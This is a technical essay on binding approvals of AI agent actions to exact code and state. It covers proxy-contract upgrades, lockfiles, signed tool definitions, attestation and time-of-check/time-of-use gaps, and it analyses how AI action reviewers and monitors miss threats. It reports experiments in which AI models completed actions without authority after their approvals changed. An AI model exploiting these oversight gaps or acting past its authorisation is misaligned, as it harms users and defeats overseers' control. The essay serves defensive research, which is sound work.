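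Even when the implementation is correct, other code may also matter. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) examines prediction-market trades that customers agreed to but that later failed on the blockchain. Altered wallets accounted for 795,628 of the 994,196 failures that the study could attribute to a cause. Most commonly, such a wallet kept Safe's official implementation and differed only in a secondary component that handles certain calls. An overseer who checked the implementation would have found the expected code. A newer variant used ordinary accounts, which can also point to code, so detectors that inspect only contract wallets missed it.

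### What automated overseers receive

People don't always look closely at what an approval screen shows them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. A separate AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

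The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is large enough that neither is likely to explain all of it. More importantly for changed targets, the danger was visible in the command, so the experiment doesn't show how well people or models would judge a harmless-looking command whose target had changed.

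A reviewer's inputs limit what it can notice. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the inputs for review requests that Claude Code itself sends, but not for the newer reviews that run on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the inputs for reviews in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Possible input | Claude Code's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | yes | yes |
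| The agent's messages to the user | no | yes |
| The agent's earlier tool calls | yes, except read-only lookups | the relevant ones |
| What those tools returned | no | the relevant results |
| Facts looked up for the review | a few, such as whether files have unsaved changes | possible, but rare |
| The target's current code | not as a separate input | only if a tool result or lookup includes it |

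Claude Code's reviewer sees code that the agent wrote during the session or that the user typed into a message. For a contract, a package or a remote tool, it normally sees only the name and the arguments of the call. If the agent reads a contract's code and then asks to make a deposit, the reviewer receives neither the lookup nor its result, so it judges the deposit without the evidence the agent relied on.

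Anthropic deliberately withheld the agent's messages and the tool results from the reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a file or web page may contain text written to manipulate an AI model, and such text can't influence a reviewer that never receives it. The reviewer also did worse in tests when it received the withheld material. Anthropic acknowledges that without this material, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a target's name in a search or made it up. In a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

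Anthropic has since begun showing its reviewer whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository. It made these additions after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. Together with new rules for handling data, the additions helped reduce the share of attacks the reviewer missed from 12% to 7%. So facts about the target improve a reviewer's decisions, even though they describe the target only at the time of the check.

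Codex's reviewer has more information and can look things up, so it could in principle read a contract's code before the deposit, though OpenAI's documentation says it rarely makes such checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's work at OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 agent actions, of which 720 reached the reviewer and 7 were refused. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

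A tool's description can also affect whether an overseer reviews a call to it. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a tool call if the tool "advertises a destructive annotation", which is a label that the tool's provider supplies. If the provider of a file-deletion tool leaves the label off, this rule doesn't apply, although a user can separately set the tool to require approval.

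In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of bad requests when shown text generated from the actual call, compared with 30% when shown the agent's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. A faithful display of the call would have helped at Bybit. But neither the generated text nor the agent's description reveals a later change in the target, because the call stays the same.

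Claude Code's default rules let the agent push code to the remote repositories the user had configured when the session began, but they don't treat a remote as trusted if someone adds or redirects it during the session. The rules have no comparable protection for a reference that stays the same while the content behind it changes. They allow the agent to install any dependency declared in a project's files, whether a lockfile fixes the exact version or the files give only a version range. A routine installation could therefore have passed review and fetched axios 1.14.1, an attacker's release, during the three hours in March 2026 when it was available.

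## Binding an approval to exact code

A lockfile made before the axios attack would have kept that installation on an older release if the installer had followed it strictly. This is an example of binding, which ties an approval to stated details so that it becomes invalid if they change. An approval needs two bindings. Request binding ties it to what the agent asked to do, such as "deposit 100 tokens in the contract at address P". Content binding ties it to what the overseer found at that address.

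### The European payment rule

Banks in the European Union have had to use request binding for most remote electronic payments since 2019. A customer confirms a payment with an authentication code, such as a number that a phone app generates. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of an EU regulation, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid, so if a customer confirms €80 to a plumber and malware then substitutes another account, the bank must reject the code. The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering, a protection that Bybit's signers lacked.

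A binding covers only the details it lists. Under the same regulation, when a customer confirms a batch of payments together, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. As the rule is written, the code would stay valid if someone moved €50 from one payee in the batch to another, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change.

AI agents often lack even this much. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for running agents and could measure the binding in eight of them. In four of those eight, the call that ran could differ from the call the user had approved.

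Request binding is usually enough for a bank payment to the plumber, but the deposit also needs content binding because a smart contract, unlike the plumber's account, runs a program when the money arrives.

### Comparing the code as well

Let H be a hash procedure such as SHA-256. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, a is the approved action, and Bind(a, s) is what it refers to when the world is in state s. At check time the overseer stores two values:

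h₁ = H(a) and h₂ = H(Bind(a, s_c)).

At use time, an action a′ may run only if

H(a′) = h₁ and H(Bind(a′, s_u)) = h₂.

If either comparison fails, the system stops and asks the overseer for approval again. The overseer has to read the new code and decide, as with the original request.

In the formula, the overseer decides what Bind returns. For a contract behind a proxy, it isn't enough for Bind to return the code at the contract's address.

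### What the deposit's approval has to record

Ethereum has an instruction that returns the hash of the code at any address. *EIP-1052* (Johnson and Bylica, 2018) proposed it partly so that one contract could check whether another's code belonged to a set of permitted implementations. The Ethereum Foundation's *test_extcodehash_changed_account()* changes a contract's balance and stored data and checks that the hash stays the same. This is why the hash of a proxy's own code doesn't change when the proxy is upgraded.

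Suppose the overseer of the 100-token deposit records four things about the proxy at P and its implementation at A. The operator then upgrades the proxy to a different implementation at B.

| What the overseer recorded | Comparison after the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Hash of the code at P | same |
| Hash of the code at A | same |
| Implementation address in P's data | differs, now B |
| Hash of the code at whatever address P's data gives | differs |

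The old implementation remains on the blockchain after the proxy stops using it, so the code at A still has the same hash. An overseer who hashes A's code at check time and again at use time will miss the upgrade unless they also reread the address in P's data.

The overseer should bind the approval to both the implementation's address and its code. On Ethereum, the address alone has been nearly enough since 2024, when EIP-6780 stopped contracts from being deleted and redeployed at the same address with different code. But some blockchains may not have adopted that rule, and the address might belong to an ordinary account whose holder can point it to new code.

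To find a proxy's implementation address, software should first read the standard storage slot for the implementation, according to the Ethereum standard ERC-1967. If that slot is empty, the software should read the beacon's address and call the beacon to get the current implementation. ERC-1967 recommends, but does not require, that the beacon's answer be the same for every caller, so a beacon could be written to return one address to the overseer and another to the proxy.

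Other proxies need different treatment. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) prints one proxy's code, which contains the implementation's address, so a hash of that code covers the address. Another proxy in the study gets the address from a separate contract. Etherscan describes a token design that keeps the address outside the two usual standard positions. Watching the blockchain's log for upgrades isn't reliable either, because proxies that follow Ethereum's *ERC-7760* don't record them in the usual log entry.

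The implementation may itself consult other contracts and data. If A gets its prices from a contract at address Q and reads a withdrawal fee from P's data, the approval for the deposit should record:

- the implementation's address and the hash of its code
- Q's address and the hash of its code, and the same for Q's implementation if Q is a proxy
- the withdrawal fee
- the address that may carry out upgrades.

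Recording the last of these doesn't prevent an upgrade, but it shows whether someone else has gained the power to make one. Hashing all of P's data would be impractical, because a deposit by any other customer would change the hash and usually invalidate the approval before it could be used. So someone who understands the contract has to choose which entries matter.

*ERC-7744* (Pechersky, 2024) proposes a public index that lists contracts by the hash of their code instead of by address. An auditor could then vouch for a piece of code wherever it appears. Pechersky warns that the index doesn't cover a contract's stored data, which may change. The index also leaves out ordinary accounts that point to a contract's code.

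The general rule is that a pin protects only the part of the chain it covers. Pinning means binding to exact content by its hash. Let x₁ to xₙ be everything the action depends on, let K be the set of links that the approval pins, and let w(I, x) again mean that someone untrusted can change x during the interval I. Such a person can change the outcome without failing the comparison if

w(I, xᵢ) is true for at least one xᵢ outside K.

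This is Bishop and Dilger's formula for file paths, with the pinned links removed. If nine of ten links are pinned, fewer people can change the outcome, but whoever controls the tenth link still can.

### Pins for packages, actions, images and scripts

Software developers can bind an approval to a target in several ways. Some establish that the content is identical to what was approved, some identify an author, and some only make a change visible.

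| Form | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | identical content of every listed package | anything a package downloads when it runs |
| Full commit hash | identical content of one project's files | other components that those files name by tag |
| Container digest | identical content of a whole program image | anything the program downloads after it starts |
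| Subresource Integrity | identical content of one web script | further scripts that it loads |
| Immutable release | identical content, while the host enforces the rule | what the next release contains |
| Signed build | a known author or build system | whether this is the code the overseer read |
| Public release log | that a change will be visible | whether anyone will look |

An npm lockfile lists the exact version and hash of each package, including the dependencies of dependencies. In its strict mode, npm rejects any file with a different hash and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of requirements. In its ordinary mode, it may instead update the lockfile to match the requirements. A lockfile protects only the project it belongs to. If developers publish that project as a package, npm normally ignores their lockfile when other people install the package, so each of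 those people needs their own.

A full commit hash fixes every file in one recorded state of a project, but it doesn't identify who wrote them. GitHub therefore advises users to check that the commit comes from the action's own repository, not someone else's copy. The hash also doesn't fix code outside the project. If an action runs another action and refers to it as "v1", the user's pin fixes the text "v1" but not the code it refers to.

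GitHub (2026) acknowledged both this gap and the difficulty of managing hashes at scale in its March plans for Actions. It intends to let a workflow file record the commit hash of every action, including those that other actions use. A mismatch would stop the run before any job started, and an update would appear as an edit that a colleague could review. GitHub aimed for a public preview in three to six months, and in May Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* (2026) still described the feature as due within the year.

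Volunteers had already built something similar. *Community tools bring lockfile support to GitHub Actions* (2025) describes a tool by Garen Torikian that records a commit hash and a SHA-256 hash for every action in a workflow, including nested ones. The build fails if the content of any action changes.

A container image, such as one of the Trivy images on Docker Hub, has a digest that covers all its parts, because the digest is the hash of a short document listing the hash of each part. Like other version tags, an image tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image, but a digest always identifies the same one.

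With Subresource Integrity, a browser runs a script only if it matches the hash in the page. Sites couldn't use this check with polyfill.io because its scripts varied.

A pin's protection also depends on how carefully people review its updates. If a program updates the hashes and nobody reads the new code, a malicious release can reach the project almost as easily as through a movable tag.

### How many projects pin

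Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026), in *Action Required*, examined 233,124 public projects that used other people's actions in June 2025. Only 16.2% followed GitHub's advice on pinning for all of those actions. That figure overstates how many projects are tied to exact code, because it counts a tag as a pin if GitHub has verified the action's creator, and the creator can still move the tag. *Pin GitHub Actions* counts only full hashes and puts the share at 3% for those of the 10,000 most-starred projects that use GitHub Actions.

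The use of hashes also seems to depend on a project's programming language. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, 15.8% of the workflows for Java projects used a hash for at least one action, about six times the share for Python.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a setting that lets administrators require full commit hashes across an organisation. Datadog's low figures up to January 2026 suggest that the setting hasn't changed habits much.

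Kubo and colleagues note that full hashes would have worked against the attack on tj-actions/changed-files, so the low rates don't mean that the method fails. They also surveyed 102 developers about five of GitHub's recommended security practices, including pinning. The main barrier was that developers didn't know about the practices, and 25.3% mentioned the burden of maintenance. Maintenance also appears to matter in the project data, where each additional workflow file lowered the odds of consistent pinning by about 3%, probably because every file is another place to forget a hash or let one go out of date. Maintainers of pinned projects also have to install security fixes deliberately, which takes time.

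### Releases, signatures and public logs

GitHub made immutable releases generally available in October 2025. Maintainers have to turn the feature on for their project, after which nobody can move the tag of a new release or replace its files. This gives users a readable version name that works much like a hash. Users still have to trust GitHub to enforce the rule, whereas anyone can check code against a hash by recomputing it. GitHub says it is moving actions towards immutable releases.

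A publisher computes a signature from the files with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed those exact files. But the publisher can use the same key to produce an equally valid signature for tomorrow's release. Signatures therefore suit an overseer who has decided to trust a publisher's future work, but they don't bind an approval to the version the overseer read unless the approval also records that version's hash. An attacker who controls a project's build system can also obtain a valid signature, as the npm attacks of August and September 2026 showed.

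A public log makes it hard for a publisher to give different people different files under the same name. The log's operator adds an entry for each release, hashes every entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left. That value depends on every entry, so altering or deleting an old entry changes it. Anyone who saved an earlier value can ask for proof that the current log only adds to the earlier one. Checking that one release is in the log takes about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or about 20 for a million.

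The programming language Go has used such a log since 2019. When someone first requests a version of a public package, the log records the version's hash, and by default Go's tools accept only files that match it. A maintainer who later moves the version's tag can't change what users with the default settings receive.

Fixing a version's contents can also preserve a bad release. In February 2025 the security company Socket reported an imitation of a popular Go database package. Go's download service had stored a malicious version in 2021, and its author had later moved the tag on GitHub to harmless code. Everyone who installed the package got the same files, as the log was designed to ensure, but anyone who reviewed it on GitHub saw different ones. Google removed the package from the download service after the report. Content binding would have helped only if the overseer had computed the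 hash from the downloaded files rather than those on GitHub.

### Signed tool definitions

Packages and scripts have hashes because their users receive the files. For the tools that AI agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, the user receives only a definition, and the standard protocol doesn't sign it. ETDI, the proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, adds a signature and a version number to each definition. The signed part includes the tool's name, description, input format and the permissions it needs. When the agent's client receives a definition, it goes through these steps:

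1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. It looks up the version and hash that the user last approved.
3. If the version is newer, it asks the user for approval again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older than the approved one, the client's own policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
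6. After an approval, it stores the new version and hash for the next comparison.

These steps would have detected the rewritten tool description in the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes. A client without ETDI could make the same comparison by storing a hash of the whole definition. The signature adds evidence of who provided the definition, which can help distinguish a trusted tool from a malicious one that copies its name and description.

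Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a wallpaper tool that a user has approved. The provider later changes the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds, but the tool is still labeled version 1.0. ETDI's rules require a new signed version when a tool's functionality changes, but the client can't check whether the provider has followed them. A dishonest provider can keep sending the old definition, which has a valid signature and a matching hash, so the client doesn't ask the user to approve the tool again.

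An unchanged definition therefore doesn't prove that the server's code is unchanged. The optional hash of the server's interface description wouldn't help, because the upload doesn't require changing the interface. The tool's declared permissions might prevent the search if something outside the tool enforces them.

### Tool lists that vendors freeze

OpenAI already binds some approvals to tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator first approves a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. If the server's developer changes the tools or inputs, the workspace keeps the old snapshot until an administrator reviews and publishes an update. ChatGPT shows the administrator what has changed in existing tools and leaves new ones switched off.

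ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a tool needs review. If the live tool is no longer compatible with the snapshot, calls to it can fail, and the error message doesn't suggest an update. After a compatible change, such as a new optional input, the tool may keep working without an update.

The snapshot can't freeze the code that runs on the server. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI locks the list of tools when a developer submits an app, but calls to those tools still go to the live server. The thread concerns apps for the public directory, whose rules have since changed, but a workspace's calls must also reach the live server to get an answer.

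According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published server in the current public directory daily. Changes that pass automated checks go live without a new submission. If a check flags a change to an existing tool, the tool keeps its previously approved definition. A flagged new tool stays unavailable.

In Anthropic's directory, the developer of a listed server can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, and needs a reviewer's approval only to change the tool names shown on the listing. A plugin consists of files, and the directory reruns its validation and security scan on each new commit and keeps serving the last published version until the new one passes.

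| Where the tool comes from | When a changed definition takes effect | When changed server code takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own server in a ChatGPT workspace | after an administrator publishes it | at once |
| Server in ChatGPT's public directory | after automated checks | at once |
| Server in Anthropic's directory | when the developer updates the server | at once |

Anthropic's Claude for Government lets administrators switch a server's tools on or off by name. The desktop app asks members for permission every time it uses a tool that administrators have switched on. Members decide whether to use tools that administrators haven't listed, so a tool that the developer adds later can become available without an administrator's decision. A policy that identifies tools by name also can't show that a tool's description has changed.

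Companies can put a gateway between their agents and the servers to keep their own record of changes. MintMCP's *Tool change notifications* describes one that stores each version of a server's tool list and shows administrators the exact words that changed. The gateway marks changes as unacknowledged until an administrator reviews them. Administrators can choose whether new tools start switched on or wait for approval. Like ChatGPT's snapshot, the record covers tool definitions but not the code behind them.

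### Attestation of a remote server

Remote attestation is the closest substitute for hashing a remote server's code. A chip in the server measures the software as it starts, which means that it computes hashes of the parts that load. Many systems combine them into one running value:

M_new = H(M_old, H(part)).

Changing any measured part or their loading order changes the final value. The chip signs this value with a private key designed never to leave the chip. A client can check the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer and compare the value with one it has approved.

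Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process alone. According to Apple's description of the design, a request works as follows:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public, append-only log.
2. Each server provides a signed statement of its own measurements, together with a public encryption key.
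3. The user's device checks the statement and looks for the measurements in the log.
4. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only servers with approved measurements can read it.

An operator who installed unlogged software could not read any requests, even though the service's address hadn't changed. Apple has also committed to publishing the software images of every production release within 90 days of logging it, so that outside researchers can examine them and confirm they match the measurements.

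But the device accepts any release in the log, not only the one that was running when the user first agreed to use the service. Apple can add a release, and devices will send requests to it, possibly weeks before researchers get the images. The log therefore makes changes visible but doesn't require anyone to approve them. An overseer who wanted full content binding would have to record one release's measurement and refuse any other release until someone had reviewed it.

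Users also have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, certifies their keys and writes the software. A third party could run the log or inspect the servers, but the certificates would still depend on the manufacturer. An attacker who obtained a genuine chip's key could sign a false measurement, and the client would accept it.

In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, a laboratory attack on servers with recent Intel and AMD chips. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines. They didn't attack Apple's servers, and Apple inspects its hardware before use partly to make physical tampering harder. With an ordinary remote service, however, the operator whose changes the overseer wants to detect also has physical access to the hardware.

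Like other pins, a measurement only detects changes to what it covers. For example, the operator of an email tool might keep its settings in a database outside the measured software. The operator could then add an address for hidden copies to the database without changing the measurement, and the server could still prove that it was running exactly the code the overseer had read.

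## Checking the target again just before acting

A recorded hash protects the deposit only if software compares it with the current code before the tokens move. Checking later shortens the time the operator has to replace the code after the check, but doesn't eliminate it. If the assistant checks at 12:59 and sends the deposit at 1:00, the operator still has a minute. Operating-system engineers had the same problem with files and found three remedies: repeating the check shortly before using the file, combining the check and the use into one indivisible step, or accessing the file through a stable handle.

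### What each remedy needs from the target

A program can repeat a check as long as it can reread what it read before. The danger is in guessing how much the remaining interval between the last check and the action matters. Dean and Hu's defence repeated the file check several times and relied on an estimate that an attack would succeed less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Borisov and colleagues then beat it in 92 of 100 trials on one operating system, 98 on another and all 100 on a third. The estimate had assumed that an attacker would usually lose each race, but Borisov's team found ways to win nearly all of them.

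If the check and the use happen in one indivisible step, nothing else can change the target between them. A single Unix system call works this way, but a sequence of calls doesn't. Dean and Hu suggested adding an option to the call that opens a file, so that the system would apply the ordinary user's rights instead of the program's while opening it. Only the operating system's maintainers can add such an option, and even a careful programmer can't build it out of separate calls.

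For files, the stable handle is the file descriptor. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)* page, later changes to the path name don't affect the descriptor.

| Remedy | What the target has to offer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check again close to use | a current state that the caller can read | a change after the last check |
| Join check and use | an operation that tests a condition and acts in one step | a change to something outside the condition |
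| Use a stable handle | a reference that stays with one object | a change inside that object |

### Web pages that change while an agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source agents that operate a web browser, using nine pages they had built and five real websites. The pages changed in three ways while the agent was deciding what to do:

- The layout moved. For example, a subscription pop-up covered the link that the agent was about to click.
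- A value changed. An air ticket went from $500 to $700 after the user had told the agent to pay no more than $600.
- Something expired, such as a one-time password that the agent had not yet submitted.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

These three agents did better on layout because they select an element by its identity in the page's underlying structure, such as one particular "Continue reading" button. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click normally fails instead of landing on something else. Many other agents click at a position on the screen and hit whatever is there at that moment. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still clicks by position, and it failed every layout case.

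An element keeps its identity when the information around it changes, so checking its identity doesn't protect against those changes. When the ticket's price rises, the "Buy" button is still the same button, so the agent clicks the element it chose and pays $700. For this purchase, Bind would have to return the price as well as the button.

The constructed pages changed on a fixed schedule, so the results don't show how often an agent would meet such a change in ordinary use. Two of the real-site cases are also rather severe, because an agent failed if it reported a share or bitcoin price that had since been updated. Those prices change every few seconds, faster than most of these agents can plan an action.

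### Validation before execution

Jiang and colleagues added a check that runs outside the AI model:

1. When the agent reads the page, software attaches two monitors to it. One records changes to the page's elements, their text and selected properties, such as whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The monitors keep recording while the model chooses an action.
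3. Immediately before the action, the software looks at the record.
4. If the record is empty, the software carries out the action and removes the monitors.
5. If the record contains a change, the software cancels the action, clears the record and alerts the user.

They tested this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted a case as failed if any run went wrong. With the check, the agent failed none of them. Merely warning the model in its instructions that pages may change made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each action, while the model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds for one step of reasoning.

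These results measure how many mismatched actions the check prevented, not how many tasks the agent finished. With the $700 ticket, the user wanted the agent to stop. But if the agent is supposed to open an advertisement in a rotating display, cancelling the click leaves the task undone, and the display may rotate again during the next attempt.

The check also left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, down from roughly 10 seconds of planning. Suppose that the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of L seconds and that the remaining gap lasts w seconds. In the simple model that Jiang and colleagues use, an attacker who schedules one change has at best a chance of

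w / L

of placing it in the gap, provided w is smaller than L. They estimated that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, so L is 5 and the chance is at most 2.6%. In two series of 1,000 real attempts, the change landed in the gap twice and three times.

Most of this protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty about when the agent will act. If an agent's planning time varied by less than the length of the gap, the model's formula would no longer apply, and an attacker could time the change to fall within the gap on every visit. At a 0.3% chance per visit, an attacker has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once if 500 such agents visit the page.

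False alarms are the more immediate problem. The monitors ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but advertisements and other changing content still trigger them on many sites. A user who gets an alert every time an advertisement refreshes will probably start dismissing alerts without reading them.

Browsers have no general operation that checks a page and acts on it in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose adding one. An agent would submit its click with a condition, such as a short digest of the button's properties, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Browser makers would have to build this, just as Dean and Hu's option needed a change to the operating system.

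### Joining two tool calls

Agents that call tools have a similar gap between calls. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, but a colleague might book that hour before the agent does. Lilienthal and Hong tried to reduce this gap by joining the two calls.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and judged whether the later tool could rely on something the earlier one had read. When the agent was about to use such a pair, the system substituted a single tool that made both calls. In the tasks involving the messaging service Slack, this reduced the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

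Combined tools save time by skipping the model's reasoning about the result of the earlier call. That is fine for booking an hour if a simple rule can tell whether the hour is free. But if the agent has to read an email before deciding whether to forward it, a combined tool would forward it without that decision. Lilienthal and Hong describe the combined tools as atomic, meaning indivisible, but a measured gap of 0.07 seconds between the two calls suggests they are not. Somebody else can still take the hour during that gap unless the service itself locks the calendar.

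The system can only join pairs that it has recognised as risky, and it missed most of them. Lilienthal and Hong labelled vulnerable cases by hand, and the automatic detector found 25% of them in the test suite's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. They attribute the misses to the detector's reliance on tool descriptions, since they had also considered the user's request and the agent's plan when labelling. Having the system reword users' requests to discourage risky plans lowered the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.

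With all three measures in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This is hard to reconcile with the hand count of 56 vulnerable tasks out of 66, or 85%, until one sees that the figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 56 of 66 | tasks whose reference solution, judged by hand, leaves an opening between two calls |
| 12%, later 8% | runs that the agent carried out and that the study classed as vulnerable |

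The paper doesn't explain how it classified the executed runs. The automatic detector may have classified them, because 14% of 55 vulnerable plans is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. In that case, the improvement is about three runs, and many more vulnerable runs went uncounted. GPT-4o was also the agent's main model. Newer models may plan differently and recognise more risky pairs, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

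### Letting the target test the condition

Unlike browsers, many databases offer conditional writes, which change a record only if a stated condition holds. The database tests the condition and makes the change in one step.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared conditional writes with an ordinary recheck followed by a separate write. It tested 16 operations on the PostgreSQL database, such as granting someone a role or deleting an unused file. When the researchers forced a change into the gap between the recheck and the write, every harmful change got through, and 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of the rechecked writes were unsafe. Conditional writes let through no unsafe change in either test, as long as the condition covered the relevant facts. A late recheck therefore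 protects well against accidental changes but very little against someone who can time a change to fall between the two steps.

The condition also determines how often harmless changes block an action. Zheng and colleagues tested three conditions in cases where something had changed but the action was still safe. Checking that nothing in the system had changed blocked all of these actions, checking that the record still had the same version number blocked 80%, and checking only the facts that made the action safe blocked none.

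Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, illustrate the difference with an agent that proposes an £80 refund, has authority for refunds up to £100, and then waits for approval. Any of these changes would raise a version number:

| Change during the wait | What should happen to the refund |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | go ahead with the new name |
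| The agent's limit falls to £90 | go ahead |
| The agent's limit falls to £50 | stop |
| The product turns out not to be defective | reconsider |
| Another worker issues the refund | stop, to avoid paying twice |

The system rechecks only the conditions that a change affects. It produced the outcome its developers had specified in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated just 15 kinds of change, and the developers had written out the conditions beforehand.

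Writing a complete list of conditions is difficult. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval. The selective check missed all five, while the cruder version check stopped three. Nobody has a short condition that separates harmless edits to a contract's code from harmful ones, so it makes sense to reject every code change and use selective conditions only for facts such as the withdrawal fee.

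A conditional write also covers only conditions the target can check itself. If the order is in one system and the refund policy in another, the policy can change without affecting the order's version number. In Zheng and colleagues' forced-change test, 9.1% of writes were unsafe when the program checked permission with a separate service before writing. Santos-Grueiro addresses this with a reservation, a single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact action and the target uses up in the same step as the write. The target then doesn't need to check with the approval service again, but the reservation remains usable until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval.

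### Why the agent shouldn't be in charge of the recheck

Santos-Grueiro found that two common agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the outside world. That leaves any recheck to the service or to the agent's own initiative.

Agents seldom recheck reliably on their own initiative. Santos-Grueiro told five AI models that they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then altered one of these during the task. When they were not notified, all five usually went ahead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 such tasks without authority. It completed none when the system notified it of the alteration, but still completed 22 when it only had a tool for looking up the current status. The tool's benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in nearly every task, and its unauthorised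 completions fell from 25 to 2.

The agent shouldn't carry the recorded version number either. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the database compared the record's current version number with the one the AI model had put in its request. Some models wrote a wrong number that occasionally matched the changed record, and 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. When ordinary software kept the number from the original read, there were no unsafe writes. The overseer's software should likewise store and compare a contract's hash without passing it through the model.

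What an agent is told after a refusal also affects whether it repeats the unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with agents using small open models. The agents tried the same unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

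### Check and call in one blockchain transaction

A blockchain can combine the check and the action into one indivisible step if both are in the same transaction. Ethereum runs transactions one at a time, so no other transaction can run between the check and the action. Each transaction takes effect completely or not at all, apart from its fee. The tokens' owner can use a small contract, or an ordinary account that points to one, to test a condition and make the deposit in the same transaction. If the operator's upgrade goes through just beforehand, the test fails, Ethereum cancels the deposit, and the owner loses only the fee.

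If the assistant instead checks the contract on its own computer and then sends an ordinary deposit, the deposit may wait several seconds or longer before Ethereum processes it, and an upgrade to the contract can take effect first.

For a proxy, however, the test may not be able to get the implementation's current address reliably. Software outside the blockchain can read the address from the proxy's stored data, but one contract can't directly read another's data and can only call its functions. If the proxy's own forwarding code includes a function that returns the implementation's address, and the overseer has checked that code, the returned address is reliable. Many proxies have no such function for ordinary callers and forward the call to the implementation. After a malicious upgrade, the call would go to the new implementation, which the operator could have written to return the old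 address.

A beacon proxy is easier to test because other contracts can read the current implementation from its beacon, though the test must also confirm that the proxy uses that beacon. A contract can also verify a cryptographic proof of another contract's stored data, but the proof only covers an earlier block, so the target could still be upgraded between that block and the deposit. An overseer who wants an indivisible check therefore has to find out what the target lets other contracts read before approving the action.

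### Code that the caller can't read

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points out that researchers study changing files and web pages separately from AI tools that a client checks once and then trusts, although both have the same underlying fault. Rashidi suggests that checking again just before use could help with both.

A client can recheck a tool's definition just before acting, for example by fetching an email tool's description again before sending an email and comparing it with the approved one. But the client can't inspect the private code on a remote server. If the operator adds a line to that code that copies every email and leaves the description unchanged, the comparison will still pass, even a millisecond before the call.

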